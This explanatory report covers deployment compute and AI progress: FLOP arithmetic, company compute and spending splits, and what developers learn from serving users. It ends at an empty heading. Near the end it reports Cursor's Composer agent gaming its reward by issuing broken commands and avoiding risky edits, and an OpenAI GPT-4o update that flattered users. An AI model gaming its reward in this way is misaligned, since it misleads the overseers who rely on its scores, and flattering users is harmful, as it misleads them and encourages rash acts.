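# Deployment compute and AI progress: serving users, synthetic data and distillation

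## What is deployment compute, and why might it matter to AI progress?

Deployment compute is the computation used to run AI models rather than to train them. Much of it serves customers, for example by generating chatbot replies or running coding agents. Developers also run models to write training data, attempt practice problems and help train smaller models, so the capacity to run today's models may affect how soon better ones arrive. Some policy analysts argue that the United States could slow Chinese AI development by withholding chips suited to running models as well as chips suited to training them.

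### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. Inference means running the trained model, which takes in text and produces new tokens one after another without changing its parameters.

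Both activities consist of arithmetic, so the same unit can measure both. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. People also measure compute in chip-hours or in money, and the choice of unit changes the answer more than one might expect.

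*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives two rules of thumb that cover most of the arithmetic. A dense model, which uses all N of its parameters on every token, takes about 2N FLOP per token to run and about 6N to train. Running it takes 2N because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sets out. Training needs this same forward pass, plus a backward pass that works out how each parameter contributed to the error and uses about twice as much compute.

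Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put the two rules into one formula for what a model costs over its lifetime:

lifetime FLOP ≈ 6N × (tokens trained on) + 2N × (tokens processed or generated)

The second count includes both the tokens that users send in and the tokens that the model sends back.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then handles one trillion tokens a day for its users, serving takes 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. After 45 days, serving has used as much compute as training.

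The 45 days doesn't depend on the size of the model, because N appears on both sides and cancels. Training takes three times as much compute per token as deployment, so deployment compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on.

The result depends on the assumption of a trillion tokens a day. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, uses an old figure of about 100 billion tokens a day from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At that rate, inference would take 450 days to use as much compute as the training run. The training run in the example is also modest by current standards. The largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, some sixteen times as much, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI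 Safety Report 2026.

The rules of thumb also leave out some operations, including attention, which relates each token to the ones before it and takes more compute as the text gets longer. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) counted all the major operations in training the open Swiss model of that name, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Their total for texts of 4,096 tokens was 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% above the estimate from the 6N rule. By the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues, attention in a model of this shape adds about 4% to the compute for a forward pass at that length and about 60% at 65,536 tokens, the longest text Apertus accepts. Serving users who feed in whole codebases therefore takes considerably more than 2N FLOP per token.

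Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the parameters active for a given token. A model with 700 billion parameters, 70 billion of them active, would use as many FLOPs as the example for both training and serving, so the 45 days would not change. The chips would still have to hold all 700 billion parameters in memory, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

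Utilisation makes the biggest difference. This is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves, and it is low when generating text because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, puts utilisation at about 10% when a model generates tokens, against 30 to 50% in training. On those figures, serving in the example would match the training run in chip-hours after 9 to 15 days. That somewhat overstates the effect, since chips can read a user's prompt in parallel and only the reply is generated token by token. A service that mostly reads long documents would take closer to 45 days. Still, a developer pays for chip-hours rather than FLOP, so an estimate in FLOP tends to understate how much of its hardware goes to running models.

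### Four uses of a developer's chips

The example assumes that a developer trains one model and then serves it. Real developers do more, so it helps to split their compute into four categories.

| Use | What the chips do | Usual place in company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Train the models that the company releases | Research and development (R&D) |
| Experiments | Test ideas, and train models that never come out | R&D |
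| Internal inference | Run models to write data, attempt practice tasks and help researchers | R&D |
| External serving | Run models for customers | Inference |

Deployment compute covers both internal inference and external serving. When a company or a journalist compares "training" with "inference", however, the inference figure normally covers only serving customers, and the compute for models that the company runs for itself is counted under training.

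For Anthropic, Epoch AI counted reported training spending as R&D compute and estimated inference spending from the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service. A 40% margin on revenue of $4.5 billion implied that inference had cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. This method leaves out internal inference. For OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI had separate reported figures for training, research and inference, but it merged the first two into R&D because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished them. The inference figure probably also missed some serving, since Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products and presumably bears that cost itself.

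Companies do not publish how much of their R&D compute goes to internal inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that its title held true at all three companies it examined, and it lists generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes, rewrites or labels) among the other uses of R&D compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would come to spend about 20% of its compute on synthetic data and another 5 to 10% on running AI researchers. This forecast is speculative, but it gives an idea of how much internal inference could be counted under R&D in the usual accounts.

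A single training run can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and producing one is inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for one common method: a forward pass to generate the rollout, a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and an ordinary training update. By the rules above, that is 2N + 2N + 6N, or 10N FLOP per token, of which 4N is spent running models without changing them. Inference takes an even larger share of chip-hours. With Somala's figures of 10% utilisation for generation and 30% for training, generating the rollouts takes as long as the training update. An estimate of a "final training run" that includes reinforcement learning therefore already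 includes a good deal of internal inference.

The cost of one of these uses has been mistaken for the total. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, a figure that helped send technology stocks plunging, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). In written testimony to a US House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that the figure covered only the final, successful pre-training run. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and all inference.

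### Why policy settled on training compute

Training looked like the natural stage to monitor because, as Ansari (2026) describes the period in *Beyond Training*, a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations, and the results defined the frontier. Heim and Koessler argued to regulators that more training compute generally meant a more capable model. They added that training compute is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A developer cannot estimate serving compute that early, because nobody knows before release how many people will use a model. So the EU and the US wrote rules that applied above a set number of training FLOP, and Ansari found that these rules place no duties on inference.

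All of this assumed that pre-training used nearly all the compute needed to make a model, which was a fair description in 2024. Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning, the further training that follows, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. In October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cited a report that xAI had spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. If that report is right, a large part of the compute used to make a frontier model now goes to running the model during reinforcement learning.

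### Three versions of the claim

People who say deployment compute matters to AI progress may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them.

The weakest version of the claim is that running models takes an amount of compute comparable to developing them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and inference. Since some of that R&D was internal inference, the share that went to running models was presumably more than half. Accounts and chip counts can settle this version of the claim, but they can't show that running models improved any of them, since a company could use half its chips to serve customers and learn nothing from them.

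A stronger version of the claim is that deployment capacity is an input to AI progress. RAND's commentary argues that deployment creates feedback loops, because models in use generate synthetic data and refine their reasoning through repeated interaction. It compares this with AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) makes a distinction that the commentary blurs, between extra inference at deployment, which gives a user a better answer, and extra inference during training, which produces data for training the next model. In Ord's example of the second, a developer has a reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and programs, keeps the good ones and trains a new base model on them, all of which it can do without customers. Testing the feedback claim requires experiments that measure whether models improve when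 they train on model output, how much more they improve with more of it, and where the gains stop. Whether customers add anything, through their money or their data, is a separate question.

The strongest version of the argument holds that if running models contributes to AI progress, restricting the hardware for running them should slow that progress. RAND and Somala both drew this conclusion about the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, and both wanted the United States to stop its sale to China. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's leading chips at raw arithmetic but has the fast memory that inference needs.

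The restriction claim does not follow from the feedback claim alone. Internal inference and external serving can run on the same chips, so a developer that loses capacity can choose which to cut. For example, a developer that splits its chips evenly between R&D and customers and then loses a quarter of them can keep every research project going by halving the compute it uses to serve customers. Its models would suffer only if it cut R&D instead to protect revenue, or if the lost revenue would have paid for its next round of chips. It could also buy other hardware, or train on the outputs of a rival's model, with the rival supplying the compute for inference. Evidence for the restriction claim has to show what developers short of chips cut, and whether their models fell behind as a result.

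## How much of AI companies' compute goes to running models?

Published or leaked figures on four AI developers allow a rough estimate of the share of their compute spending that goes to serving customers. In 2024 and 2025, that share ranged from about 5% at Z.ai, a small Chinese developer, to 36–50% at OpenAI. These figures exclude running models for internal use, so the total share spent on running models was higher.

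### Spending by company

The figures vary in quality. Epoch AI based its figures for 2024 on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. Firmer numbers came later, when the newsletter writer Zitron published the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified the documents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives different figures for 2025, with $16.3 billion of reported cloud spending, about $8 billion of it for R&D.

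Anthropic's figures for 2025 come from press reports of its own projections that December. Epoch AI expects them to be close to the final results because they came so late in the year. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two smallest companies, have the best-documented figures because they had to publish detailed accounts before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share | Source and method |
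|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI, from investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 36% | Zitron, from audited accounts, payments to Microsoft only |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Epoch AI, from reported cloud spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI, from reported projections and gross margin |
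| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI, from the listing documents |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI, from the listing documents |

The share is inference divided by inference plus R&D compute.

The estimate that inference made up 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 depends on an accounting assumption. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise that to $3 billion and lower the inference share to 23%. The share could also be higher. According to the audited accounts, OpenAI's total cost of revenue in 2024, meaning what it spent to deliver its products, was $2.65 billion. If all of that had gone on chips, the share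 would have been 35%. Unless OpenAI booked a lot of its serving costs elsewhere, the share was about a quarter to a third.

The 40% estimate for Anthropic could be a little high because the gross-margin method treats the whole cost of revenue as compute. Anthropic paid about $360 million in 2025 to cloud companies that sell its Claude models on their own platforms, according to a report that Epoch AI cites. If the cost of revenue included those payments, inference cost about $2.3 billion and the share was 36%.

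The shares at the two Chinese companies are low mostly because the companies sell little and so need few chips to serve customers. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent nearly seven times that on R&D compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, so other firms can run them on their own chips, and neither company's accounts include that compute.

### Did OpenAI spend a third or a half on serving in 2025?

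OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that inference takes a smaller share of compute than the roughly half that Epoch AI estimated in September 2026. OpenAI's R&D expenses were $19.18 billion and its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, but both can include staff and other costs. Its payments to Microsoft are a closer guide to how compute is split. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under R&D, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models, and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. On these figures, inference accounts for 36% of the payments.

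OpenAI's other suppliers might have done more of the serving. Epoch AI lists Oracle and CoreWeave alongside Microsoft as OpenAI's principal providers by 2026. But the Microsoft payments leave only about $1.45 billion of OpenAI's cost of revenue. Even if all of that paid other companies for serving, and none of them did any R&D work for OpenAI, serving would still have taken only 41%.

Free users could account for more of the gap. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. A company can reasonably treat the cost of serving free users as a cost of revenue, or as marketing, since some of them may later subscribe. The published figures don't show which OpenAI chose, but they include a further $527 million paid to Microsoft under sales and marketing, which would fit the second treatment. Counting that as serving, on top of the generous assumption about other suppliers, brings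 serving's share to 43%. An even split isn't impossible, but it would require either that about $1.3 billion of the "R&D" payments were for serving, or that about $2.6 billion of serving by other suppliers was recorded as marketing.

The two sets of figures also have different totals. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI uses for cloud spending with all suppliers. The $10.59 billion under R&D is also more than Epoch AI's $8 billion for all R&D compute. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for something other than chips, or the press reports behind Epoch AI's figures may have been too low. The audited payments are better evidence of how much OpenAI spent, but not of what it bought. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "between a third and a half".

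The difference matters for the claim that running models took more than half of OpenAI's compute. If serving took only 36%, the claim is true only if internal inference made up more than a fifth of R&D compute. That is plausible, but no published figure confirms it.

Both estimates leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI puts at up to about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them at that upper limit would raise the inference share from 36% to about 49% in one estimate and from 50% to about 60% in the other. But Microsoft controls these chips, so OpenAI can't move them to research. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips that serve Claude on other companies' platforms, about a tenth of its total compute, so the figures in the table already include them.

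### Anthropic's 2026 filing

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, while revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion. For the second quarter of 2026 alone, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and had $11.6 billion in revenue. Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about two dollars in the first half of 2025 to about 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

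The reported expense doesn't separate training from serving, but the revenue figures allow some guesses. If the gross margin had stayed at the 40% reported for 2025, serving customers in the first half of 2026 would have cost $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, so the margin has almost certainly risen. Serving would have taken about 73% of the total at a 60% margin, or about 36% at an 80% margin, which would be a smaller share than in 2025.

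That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic's compute shifted towards serving or towards research. But even with an 80% margin, Anthropic would have spent nearly five times as much on serving as a year earlier, assuming that the margin for 2025 as a whole also held in the first half of that year. On the same assumptions, R&D compute would have grown about three and a half times. Anthropic's total compute was growing so fast that it could serve more customers without shrinking its research.

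AI companies' spending on compute has kept growing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

### How much of R&D goes to final training runs

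Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only a minority of R&D compute spending. They put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

For the two Chinese companies, they took R&D compute from the listing documents and estimated the cost of each released model separately. They divided the FLOP needed to train each model by the speed a chip would achieve in practice to get chip-hours, then multiplied those by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For pre-training, they assumed that chips achieved 15 to 35% of their peak speed. Since companies pay for compute some months before a model comes out, they matched each year of spending with the models released over a year starting one quarter later. They then ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws from the ranges to get a spread of possible costs.

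OpenAI publishes less about its models, so Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the most expensive one in the period, from the size of the data centre. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends of all its ranges gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that the estimate of about $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs is rough. Even $1.2 billion for GPT-4.5 would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

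MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million and the other models cost what Denain and Wu think most likely, final runs would have taken about 48% of MiniMax's R&D compute, still just under half.

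The underlying data are also inconsistent or incomplete in places. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million over four quarters, while the Epoch AI figure in the table above is $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. Both can be right only if they count different things, and a higher four-quarter total would lower the share of final runs. Z.ai's figure covers only the compute it bought from other companies, and including its own hardware would lower its share too. For reinforcement learning, the article gives a chip utilisation range of 5 to 20% in its main text but 1 to 10% in its appendix. The lower range would make that stage more expensive and raise the share of final runs.

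None of this changes the finding for OpenAI, because final training runs would have to cost five times the estimate to reach half of its R&D compute spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 7% of its total compute budget on final runs, 26% on serving users, and the remaining two-thirds on other R&D.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can skip experiments that others have already done. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of large-scale training on Claude's outputs, fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so they can't confirm or refute the prediction.

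Newer evidence on other uses of R&D compute is limited. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. In Anthropic's own snapshot of one week in July, R&D led by AI systems took about 12% of its AI R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% may include training as well as internal inference, because an AI system doing research can launch training experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. Growth like that would soon make compute splits from 2024 and 2025 out of date.

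### Why money, chip-hours and FLOP give different shares

All of the shares so far are shares of money, and they can change a good deal in other units.

A company might spend equal amounts on serving and training, but use older H100 chips to serve customers and newer GB200 chips to train. In August 2025, an H100 cost about $1.30 an hour and a GB200 about $3.30, according to survey prices that Epoch AI cites. At those prices, the same budget buys two and a half times as many hours on H100s, so serving would take 72% of the company's chip-hours.

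A GB200 also does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per hour at full speed, so the two halves of the budget buy the same peak capacity. But at 10% utilisation for serving and 30% for training, serving accounts for only 25% of the FLOP performed, compared with half of this company's spending and nearly three-quarters of its chip-hours.

The same adjustment changes the figures for real companies. If Anthropic's serving chips ran at 10% of their peak in 2025 and its R&D chips at 30%, serving's 40% share of spending would be about 18% of FLOP. That is probably too low. Denain and Wu point out that chips are less busy during research than during a final training run, because jobs fail and chips wait between experiments, and that R&D includes internal inference. If R&D chips averaged 15%, serving would have taken about 31% of FLOP.

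Final training runs keep their chips busier than other work does, so they make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilisation and the rest of its R&D achieved 15%, the 9.6% of R&D compute spending that went to final runs would have paid for about 17 or 18% of the R&D FLOP. These utilisation figures are illustrative, and no company has published its own for every kind of work.

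Chip-hours are the most useful unit for estimating what a developer could do with its hardware if it served fewer customers, provided the chips are of the same kind. FLOP matter more for rules that count training compute. A share calculated from a FLOP figure for training and a spending figure for inference is meaningless because the two figures are in different units.

### How much capacity there is in total

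Shares also don't measure total compute, which has grown quickly. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total peak speed, by working out which Nvidia chips OpenAI probably added each year. It estimated about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from cloud spending and rental prices gave a similar figure for the end of 2025, 1.64 million.

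Applying the spending shares to these totals gives a rough estimate of how OpenAI's serving and R&D capacity grew. OpenAI had perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents for serving at the end of 2024 and between 630,000 and 870,000 a year later, a six- to ninefold increase. Its R&D capacity grew three- to fourfold over the same period, even as serving took a rising share. These estimates assume that each year's spending split also applied to the chips in use at the end of that year.

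Epoch AI made similar estimates for four other frontier developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

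The estimates for Google and Meta involve the most guesswork. Both companies own huge numbers of chips, but they also use them to recommend content and choose advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to other firms. Neither company discloses how much compute its AI lab gets.

The five labs' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though some had not yet been installed. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the labs used roughly half. OpenAI alone had 10 to 15%.

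The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, image and video generators, smaller developers' models and much else. A frontier lab that is short of capacity can therefore rent more instead of cutting research, if it has the money and a willing supplier. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its rival xAI had built.

Counting H100-equivalents understates growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with a measure of how well each chip runs agents, and found that the world's capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak computing power could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as before, largely because newer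 chips are better suited to it. A developer that kept spending the same share of its budget on running models could generate far more output each year, for customers or for its own training data.

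## What does a developer gain from serving users?

Serving customers can help a developer build better models in two ways. Customers provide revenue and attract investors and lenders, and this money pays for more chips. Customers' use of a model also helps the developer see where it succeeds and fails. But a chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time, so serving can also hold research back.

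### How serving pays for chips

Serving helps to fund research only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Anthropic's gross margin was 40% in 2025, so each dollar it spent on serving brought in about $1.67 and left 67 cents for everything else. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens to customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That is a margin of about 85%, so each dollar spent on serving brought in $6.78 and left $5.78 for research, staff and other costs. If the $2.4 billion leaves out some serving, such as for free users, the true margin is lower.

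What a developer gains from serving users also depends on who runs the chips. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's platforms, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Microsoft's serving of those models therefore no longer directly funds OpenAI's research.

In 2025, Anthropic's compute cost more than its customers paid, and investors covered the difference. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. That is much less than the $122 billion the company held in cash and short-term investments, most of which came from investors. They put in $65 billion in late May alone, after Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $40 billion in a few months.

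Lenders have also paid for chips on the strength of revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue jumped in 2026. About $34.5 billion of it was for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and the arrangement worked as follows:

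1. Anthropic committed to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company set up for the purpose borrowed the money, to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's lease payments go towards repaying the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if it stops paying.
4. Broadcom, which benefits when more TPUs are installed, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt.

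Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported portion. So some investors were willing to bet directly on Anthropic's future customers for higher interest. But most of the money depended on Broadcom, a supplier with a longer track record and its own reasons to help.

Anthropic now has to earn that revenue. Estimates of its total compute commitments range from $542 billion (Forlini) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), depending on what they count. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal eight to twelve years of revenue. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its compute contracts by value, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. If those customers left, Anthropic would have to pay for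 the chips from its reserves or find someone else to use them.

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe this process as a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. OpenAI's growth fits this description. Its annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. But revenue and compute spending growing together doesn't show which caused the other, since a company with more chips can also serve more customers. The loan contracts are better evidence that revenue leads to compute, because they tie the purchase of particular chips to payments that Anthropic must make.

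### Developers that advanced without much revenue

Several developers have bought large amounts of compute with little revenue from users. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $28 million in 2022, the year before it released GPT-4. xAI's annual revenue before its merger with SpaceX was below $1 billion, by You and Bye's estimate. Yet by the end of 2025, xAI had about half as much computing power as Anthropic, which had at least nine times its revenue.

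xAI's later decisions fit the revenue argument better. Its deal to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic also covered part of Colossus 2 and was worth up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Forlini reports that by October, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Chips that investors had paid for thus went to a rival with more customers. The deals don't show that xAI gave up on research, since it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

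Google and Meta can pay for their AI labs from other businesses, so they could still buy chips if the labs lost most of their users. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100 chips and Meta about 2.3 million, though both also use them for other work. Their ability to spend is still limited. Epoch AI notes that capital spending now takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies.

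A developer can therefore advance without revenue for at least a few years. Revenue matters most to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no rich parent company and have signed contracts they can pay for only if future sales are very large. The Chinese AI companies that You and Bye mention each had revenue below $1 billion a year, so they would have lost much less research money by serving fewer customers.

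### What developers learn from use

A thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or code that the user keeps can serve as the score in reinforcement learning. Staff can also study a model's failures and write new tests or practice tasks to help fix them.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) is one of the clearest published accounts of training on live use. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The company trained Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, using data from more than 400 million requests a day.

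In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance that the programmer accepts is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise its score should make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is higher than that and otherwise show nothing. Cursor's actual scoring also depended on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

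The method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't give a correct estimate of how to improve the new one. Cursor therefore released new versions to users throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next step. The computation that served each request also produced a rollout for training, which the programmer scored for free.

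The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which improves the product but is weak evidence that the model became better at writing code.

Cursor later used the same approach on Composer, a coding agent that carries out longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens of user interactions. In A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and Cursor had already trained the model, mainly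 in simulated coding environments. Cursor says it used live data because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

Training on live use also rewarded some bad behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the scoring. GitHub had a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to measure how much of the accepted code users kept.

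Cursor benefited from its users without building its own model from scratch. It based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as Moonshot confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor then did a good deal of its own training, using data from its users to refine a model that Moonshot had built without that data.

#### When user feedback made a model worse

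In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment that didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

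The A/B tests before the release didn't catch the problem, because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had added to training, so they were a poor check on that rating's effects. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

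By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and it later added sycophancy tests to its release process. This case supports using deployment to discover failures more than it supports using ratings as a reward. Discovering failures may also require fewer users than training on ratings, since OpenAI's A/B tests involve only a small number of users. A developer with half as many users would probably still learn about most common problems.

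In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman made a broader case for learning from use. He said that OpenAI's models had done very well in programming competitions but had never seen the messy code that companies use. In about mid-2025, a team began to look for these gaps and to build training data and environments to fill them. Experience with users could plausibly improve a model's abilities in this way, though Brockman gave no measure of how much it helped.

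#### Which conversations can developers train on?

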